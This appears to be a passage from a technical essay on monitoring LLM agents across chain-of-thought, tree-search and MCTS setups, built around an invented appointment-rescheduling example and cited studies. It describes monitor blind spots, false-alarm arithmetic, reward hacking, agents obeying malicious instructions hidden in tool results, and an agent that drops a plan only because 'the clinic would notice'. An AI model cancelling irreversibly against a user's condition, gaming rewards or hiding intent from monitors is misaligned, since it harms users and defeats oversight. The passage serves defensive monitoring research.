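A fixed format makes it easier to test whether a model uses what it writes, because an experimenter can change one field and calculate what should follow. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Breaking the Chain* with grading rubrics, fact-checking checklists, database queries and traces of a program's variables. The last two are close to formal languages. Suppose a program doubles 3 and adds 1, and the model's trace is 3, 6, 7. If the experimenter changes the 6 to 8, a model that relies on the trace should answer 9.

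The models often kept their original answer after an edit. The largest one, Qwen3-235B, gave an answer that matched its own program trace in 74% of cases, but its answers matched the trace both before and after the edit in only 16%. It could presumably work out the answer from the program and ignore the trace. Models were generally even less responsive to edits that corrected a mistake, which suggests that they weren't just sensibly ignoring false traces.

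The gap between the two measures mostly fell below 3 percentage points when the model had to pass the structure to a tool that calculated the result. In that setup, the structure determines the result by design. The smaller gap doesn't show how the model produced the structure, and a model could still fill in a rubric to reach a grade it had already chosen. Similarly, when LogicTrack's solver confirms a step, that doesn't show how the model produced it.

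Training a model to satisfy a parser could widen this gap, as with penalties on the chain of thought. Somov and colleagues found a similar problem on fact-checking when they trained Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that followed an edited structure. The share of answers that agreed with the model's own checklist rose from 72% to 93%, but the share that also agreed after an edit went from 31% to 29%. A developer who checked only ordinary outputs would have seen a large improvement. On chemistry grading, the same training helped, raising the share that also agreed after an edit from 52% to 73%.

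Cui and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning on the cues partly because a model might learn to earn the reward without behaving as intended. They didn't test how later training would affect the cues.

### A fixed place to look

A format is most useful when a program can compare its content with the tool record. Suppose that before every cancellation, the appointment agent has to write a line stating the purpose, the slot to cancel and the ID of the confirmed new slot. The agent's software can refuse any cancellation without this line, so every completed cancellation has one in the log. A program can also check whether the clinic's system returned that ID, and whether the next call cancels the slot named in the line. The line also gives someone investigating a complaint a clear place to start reading.

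The program can also use the purpose field to identify cancellations that are part of a move, so it can require a confirmed new slot for those without blocking patients who only want to cancel. But it can't check the stated purpose against the tool record. If the agent mistook a request to move an appointment for a cancellation, it would write "cancel only" and the program would allow the call. Someone could find the mistake only by comparing the field with the patient's message.

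## How does the same monitoring task change from one pattern to another?

No published study seems to have compared monitors on the same tasks across chain-of-thought, tree-of-thought and MCTS. Any comparison therefore has to be inferred from how the three methods work. Researchers have measured false alarms and the timing of interventions, but only on agents that weren't running a tree search, so applying those results to a search is also an inference.

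This time, the patient wants the scheduling agent to move an appointment from Monday at 10:30 to Thursday. As before, the agent must keep the old slot until the clinic has confirmed a new one. All three records of this task are invented.

### The appointment as a chain

| Line | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | thought | "They want Thursday. The clinic only allows one booking per patient, so the Monday slot has to go first." |
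| 2 | call | `cancel("Mon 10:30")`: success |
| 3 | call | `find_slots("Thu")`: none |

The monitor should alert on line 1, and the agent's software should refuse line 2. The ordering rule described earlier is enough to catch line 2, but line 1 needs a reader because a search for the word "cancel" would miss it. Line 1 is worth reading even if the rule works, because the supposed limit of one booking explains the mistake. If the limit is real, the agent can't do what the patient asked and should tell them.

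Reading line 1 may not give the monitor extra time, though. A model often writes a thought and the resulting tool call in a single response, so both reach the monitor together. The monitor can prevent the cancellation only if the agent's software holds the call until the monitor finishes.

### The appointment as a tree

Suppose the controller asks for two candidates at a time, keeps the better one, and carries out nothing until the plan is complete.

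| Node | Parent | Thought | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | root | "Look for a Thursday slot and leave Monday alone for now." | 8 | kept |
| t2 | root | "Cancel Monday, then look for a Thursday slot." | 3 | dropped |
| t3 | t1 | "If there's a free slot, cancel Monday and book it." | 7 | kept |
| t4 | t1 | "If there's a free slot, book it, wait for the confirmation, then cancel Monday." | 6 | dropped |

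The monitor should alert on t3, where the agent would cancel after finding a free slot but before the clinic confirms it. To catch this, a reader has to notice the difference between "free" and "confirmed". The most obvious violation is t2, but the controller has already dropped it.

The monitor can still act until the controller carries out the plan, which may be several model calls later. The record also contains a safe replacement, t4, which scored only one point less. But if the controller acted on each node immediately after keeping it, the monitor would have as little time as with a chain.

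### The appointment as MCTS

Here the reward is 1 if the patient ends up with a Thursday appointment and 0 otherwise.

| Trial | First step | Rest of the trial | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: book first | clinic confirms Thursday, agent cancels Monday | 1 |
| 2 | B: cancel first | agent books Thursday, clinic confirms | 1 |
| 3 | B: cancel first | no slot on Thursday, patient has no appointment | 0 |
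| 4 | A: book first | no slot on Thursday, patient keeps Monday | 0 |

A and B both have two visits and an average of 0.5, so the controller has no statistical reason to prefer the safe order. The monitor should alert on trial 2, because that trial violated the condition the patient set and still received the full reward. The developer then needs to correct the reward as well as block the cancellation.

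When trials are simulated, as in RAP, the monitor can intervene any time before the agent carries out its final choice. When trials are real, as in LATS, the controller usually tries every child node once, so an agent that lists "cancel first" as an option will probably carry it out. The check then has to run before every tool call.

| | Chain | Tree | MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | a stretch of prose or a tool call | a node with a parent, score and status | a trial with a path and reward, plus running counts |
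| Alternatives visible | the ones the model mentions | every candidate, if the controller saves dropped nodes | every child, but the steps of a rollout only if someone saves them |
| Reason for the choice | prose, which may be unfaithful | a rank or threshold, applied to scores that may need explaining | an average and a bonus, based on rewards that may need explaining |
| Volume in this example | about 10 thoughts | about 100 | about 1,000 |
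| What still needs semantic reading | what the model decided and whether it changed its mind | whether a kept thought breaks the rule, and whether the evaluator's reason is sound | whether a trial earned its reward in an acceptable way |
| Last chance to act | before the call | before the controller carries out the plan | before the final choice if trials are simulated, before each call if they are real |

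The volumes are based on a five-level tree with up to five nodes per level and five candidates per node, and an MCTS run with 100 trials of ten steps each. Chains can be far longer than ten thoughts. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens.

### False alarms per task

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless thoughts. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over $n$ harmless thoughts is $1 - 0.99^n$. That is about 10% for a chain of 10 thoughts, 63% for 100 thoughts and over 99.9% for an MCTS run of 1,000 thoughts. If every flag interrupts the agent, the monitor would interrupt almost every harmless MCTS run of that size.

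In a search, the monitor's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because branches share the text above them and often repeat one another. Suppose the 1,000 thoughts fall into 20 groups of 50 near-copies, and the monitor flags either all of a group or none of it. The chance of at least one false alarm is then $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. The average is still 10 false flags per search, but a search with any false flags has at least 50, which the monitor could merge into one alert.

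Dependence between errors can also make false alarms more common. If the monitor made exactly one mistake in every 100 thoughts, every harmless 100-thought tree would have a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that, with an error rate of $p$ on each of $n$ items, the chance of a false alarm per task lies between $p$ and $\min(1, np)$, whatever the dependence. A developer who wants false alarms in at most 1% of 1,000-thought searches could therefore require an error rate of one in 100,000 per thought. But a threshold strict enough to achieve that rate would probably miss many real violations.

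The alternative is to set the threshold on whole tasks. Gao's method needs at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-\alpha)$ independent harmless tasks to establish with 95% confidence that false alarms affect at most a share $\alpha$ of harmless tasks. That is 59 tasks for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. A search with 1,000 harmless thoughts still counts as one task. At about $100 per tree, the cost of the maths searches by Xiang and colleagues, 299 searches would cost about $30,000.

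Gao also shows that a good average score can be misleading. An agent attempted each task ten times, and in some attempts it obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a tool result. A probe that read the agent's activations had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, set for a 10% limit, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. The study had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases, so the detection result is tentative. Gao describes the ten attempts as a stress test, but MCTS makes repeated attempts by design.

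*E-valuator* (Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) controls the false-alarm rate for a whole run by testing the sequence of scores. At each step, it computes how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. For a 1% limit, it raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds 100. If the score distributions for failing and successful runs are known exactly, a successful run has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching that level, even though its scores depend on one another. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a less conservative threshold that should catch more failures, but its false-alarm guarantee holds only with high probability over the calibration sample.

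*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) instead adds up small deviations over a run, so that even a slow drift can trigger an alarm. Both methods are designed for a single sequence. In a tree's log, two neighbouring lines may belong to different branches, so a developer would have to apply the method to each path from the root and divide the false-alarm limit among the paths.

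### Considered and executed steps

The sentence "Cancel Monday first" could be a dropped candidate, part of a plan the controller has kept, a prediction in a simulated trial, or the explanation of a call that has already run. Besides the node's text, an alert therefore needs to show whether the model withdrew the thought, whether the controller kept it, and whether any call followed. In a search, the log can have fields for the last two, but finding out whether the model withdrew the thought still requires reading the prose.

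Taking a thought's standing into account also reduces false alarms. If only thoughts on the chosen path can stop the agent, a simulated search with 1,000 thoughts might have only ten that can. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of thoughts, the chance of a false alarm would fall from near certainty to about 10%.

In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to make a similar distinction in chains of thought. A user describes what to look for, and the monitor classifies whether it shaped the model's reasoning or behaviour, rather than merely being mentioned. Concrete steps towards sabotage count even if the attempt fails. With specific descriptions, OwlSight scored 86 out of 100 on sabotage but only 18 on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. A coin flip would score 25 on this measure. Yan and colleagues used one threshold for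 every category, which may explain some of the difference. OwlSight doesn't receive tool results, so it couldn't determine whether a planned cancellation had gone through.

Some steps are worth reporting even if they had no effect. If the agent tries to cancel Monday's appointment and the clinic's system returns an error, the agent has still acted on the forbidden plan. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about traces that describe an attempt to exploit the evaluator. A developer can keep such a run as a test case for monitors even if the exploit failed and the final code looks acceptable.

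The agent's reason for dropping a step also matters. A careful agent should write "Cancel Monday first? No, they asked to keep it", and an alert on that would be a nuisance. "Cancel Monday first? No, the clinic would notice" should be reported, because the agent might go ahead when nobody is watching. In a tree, a forbidden candidate that lost by one point also deserves attention, since a slightly different score would have led to its selection. But some candidates will be bad when the controller prompts the model for five options, so a single forbidden candidate in a tree is weaker evidence about the model than the same idea in a chain, where nobody asked for alternatives.

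These reports don't need to interrupt the agent. A developer could review them once a week and look for forbidden plans that recur.

### How long should a monitor wait?

An agent that makes a mistake may correct it without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents using desktop programs or websites. The agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors on desktop tasks, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so today's agents may do better still.

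Duan and colleagues then tried to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. Depending on the model, their method identified 59 to 75% of the errors that remained unresolved. They gave the method the step that contained the error, so the result doesn't measure how early a monitor would detect one. They also didn't intervene in any run, so the study can't show whether intervening would have helped.

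The recovery rates are also a poor guide to how well an agent would recover from a mistake with the appointment. An agent can correct a click on the wrong field by clicking on the right one, but if it cancels the Monday slot, it may be unable to get the slot back, however quickly it notices the mistake.

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) identifies three moments in an unsafe run: the first step where the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step where stopping still prevents the harm. In the chain, the risk becomes visible in line 1. The cancellation breaks the rule and, if the clinic releases the slot at once, is also the last chance to stop. If the clinic held cancelled slots for ten minutes, the last chance would come later.

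Gu and colleagues trained monitors to let the agent continue before any risk is visible, to ask a question while an answer could still help, and to stop the agent at the last preventable step. They compared these monitors with others on five benchmarks:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs wrongly interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
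| StepSafe-4B | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |

AgentDoG and ShieldAgent let few unsafe runs through, but only because they also interrupt most safe ones. In a separate analysis of timing, StepSafe-4B first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe runs and one action earlier in another 29.4%. In 19.5%, it intervened two or more actions before that step, which Gu and colleagues attribute to false alarms or to stopping actions unrelated to the harm.

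Interrupting an agent too early can lower its success rate. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, gave agents a critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the prompt. On HotpotQA, this reduced the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to between 35% and 39%. All the losses on that benchmark came from interventions at the first two steps, when the agent had been on course to succeed.

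Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without the critic, $r$ the share of those that it rescues, and $d$ the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The success rate changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only when $p > d/(r+d)$. On a simulated household benchmark where one agent failed about 89% of the time, Vasudev and colleagues estimated $r$ at 12% and $d$ at 56%, which puts the threshold at about 82%. Intervening did help there, but by only 2.8 percentage points in the full test.

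Suppose the scheduling agent makes its mistake in 5% of moves. A check that blocks unconfirmed cancellations might rescue 90% of those runs and spoil 2% of the others, for a threshold of about 2%, so it would be worthwhile. A monitor that interrupts the agent at the first worrying thought might rescue 50% and spoil 10%. Its threshold would be about 17%, so it would do more harm than good. (These rates are invented.)

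Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first two steps. That would be a mistake in the appointment task, because the agent's first call is the cancellation. A monitor could reasonably wait before commenting on the agent's reasoning, but a check on irreversible calls has to run from the start.

Another option is to let several runs finish and choose the best. According to the paper's results table, perfect prediction of failures would have gained 4 to 8 percentage points on HotpotQA, while a perfect choice between two finished runs would have gained 7 to 11 (the paper's text gives 11 to 17). Tree search and MCTS already make choices like this. If actions are irreversible, though, letting several runs finish is safe only when the trials are simulated.

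Even a well-timed monitor can check too rarely. In Wang and colleagues' trials with faults planted in simulated tasks, interrupting the agent during the run raised the share of trials without unsafe operations from 50% to 87.5%. In the remaining failures, the agent did something irreversible before the next check. People also have to respond to a monitor's alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

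### A chain inside every node

None of these studies tested a monitor on a mixed system, where each node of an external search contains its own in-text search, so what follows is reasoning too. The chain behind t1 might read:

> I could cancel Monday first. No, they want to keep it until the new one is confirmed. So I'll look for a Thursday slot and leave Monday alone for now.

The controller stores the last sentence as the node's thought and marks the node as kept. If the monitor treated every sentence in the chain as kept, it would wrongly report that the agent planned to cancel Monday first. It has to check both the node's status and whether the model kept or rejected the idea within the chain. A cancellation is imminent only if the model still intends it and the controller has kept the node. If the controller has dropped the node, the monitor should check whether a trial already carried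 out the cancellation.

The controller may also pass only the stored sentence to the next node. The model that writes t3 would receive "leave Monday alone for now" without the reason, and could easily treat finding a free slot as enough. An investigator would need the exact prompt for t3 to discover this, because the full chain behind t1 would suggest that the prompt included the patient's condition.

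If the provider returns only summaries of the model's reasoning, the external tree can be complete while most of the search within the reasoning text is missing. A developer who sees every node might wrongly assume they have seen every option the model considered.

A tree also multiplies the amount of text to monitor. A tree with 100 nodes and 2,000 tokens of reasoning per node contains 200,000 tokens, not counting any reasoning by the evaluator. OwlSight's method for reading long chains could help. It splits a chain into overlapping windows, scores each window with the same question and task description, and averages the two highest scores. A monitor could apply this method to every node and get the node's status from the controller.

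But one window might contain "I could cancel Monday first" while the agent drops the idea in a later window. The monitor would therefore need to reread the whole chain of any node with a high score before raising an alert.
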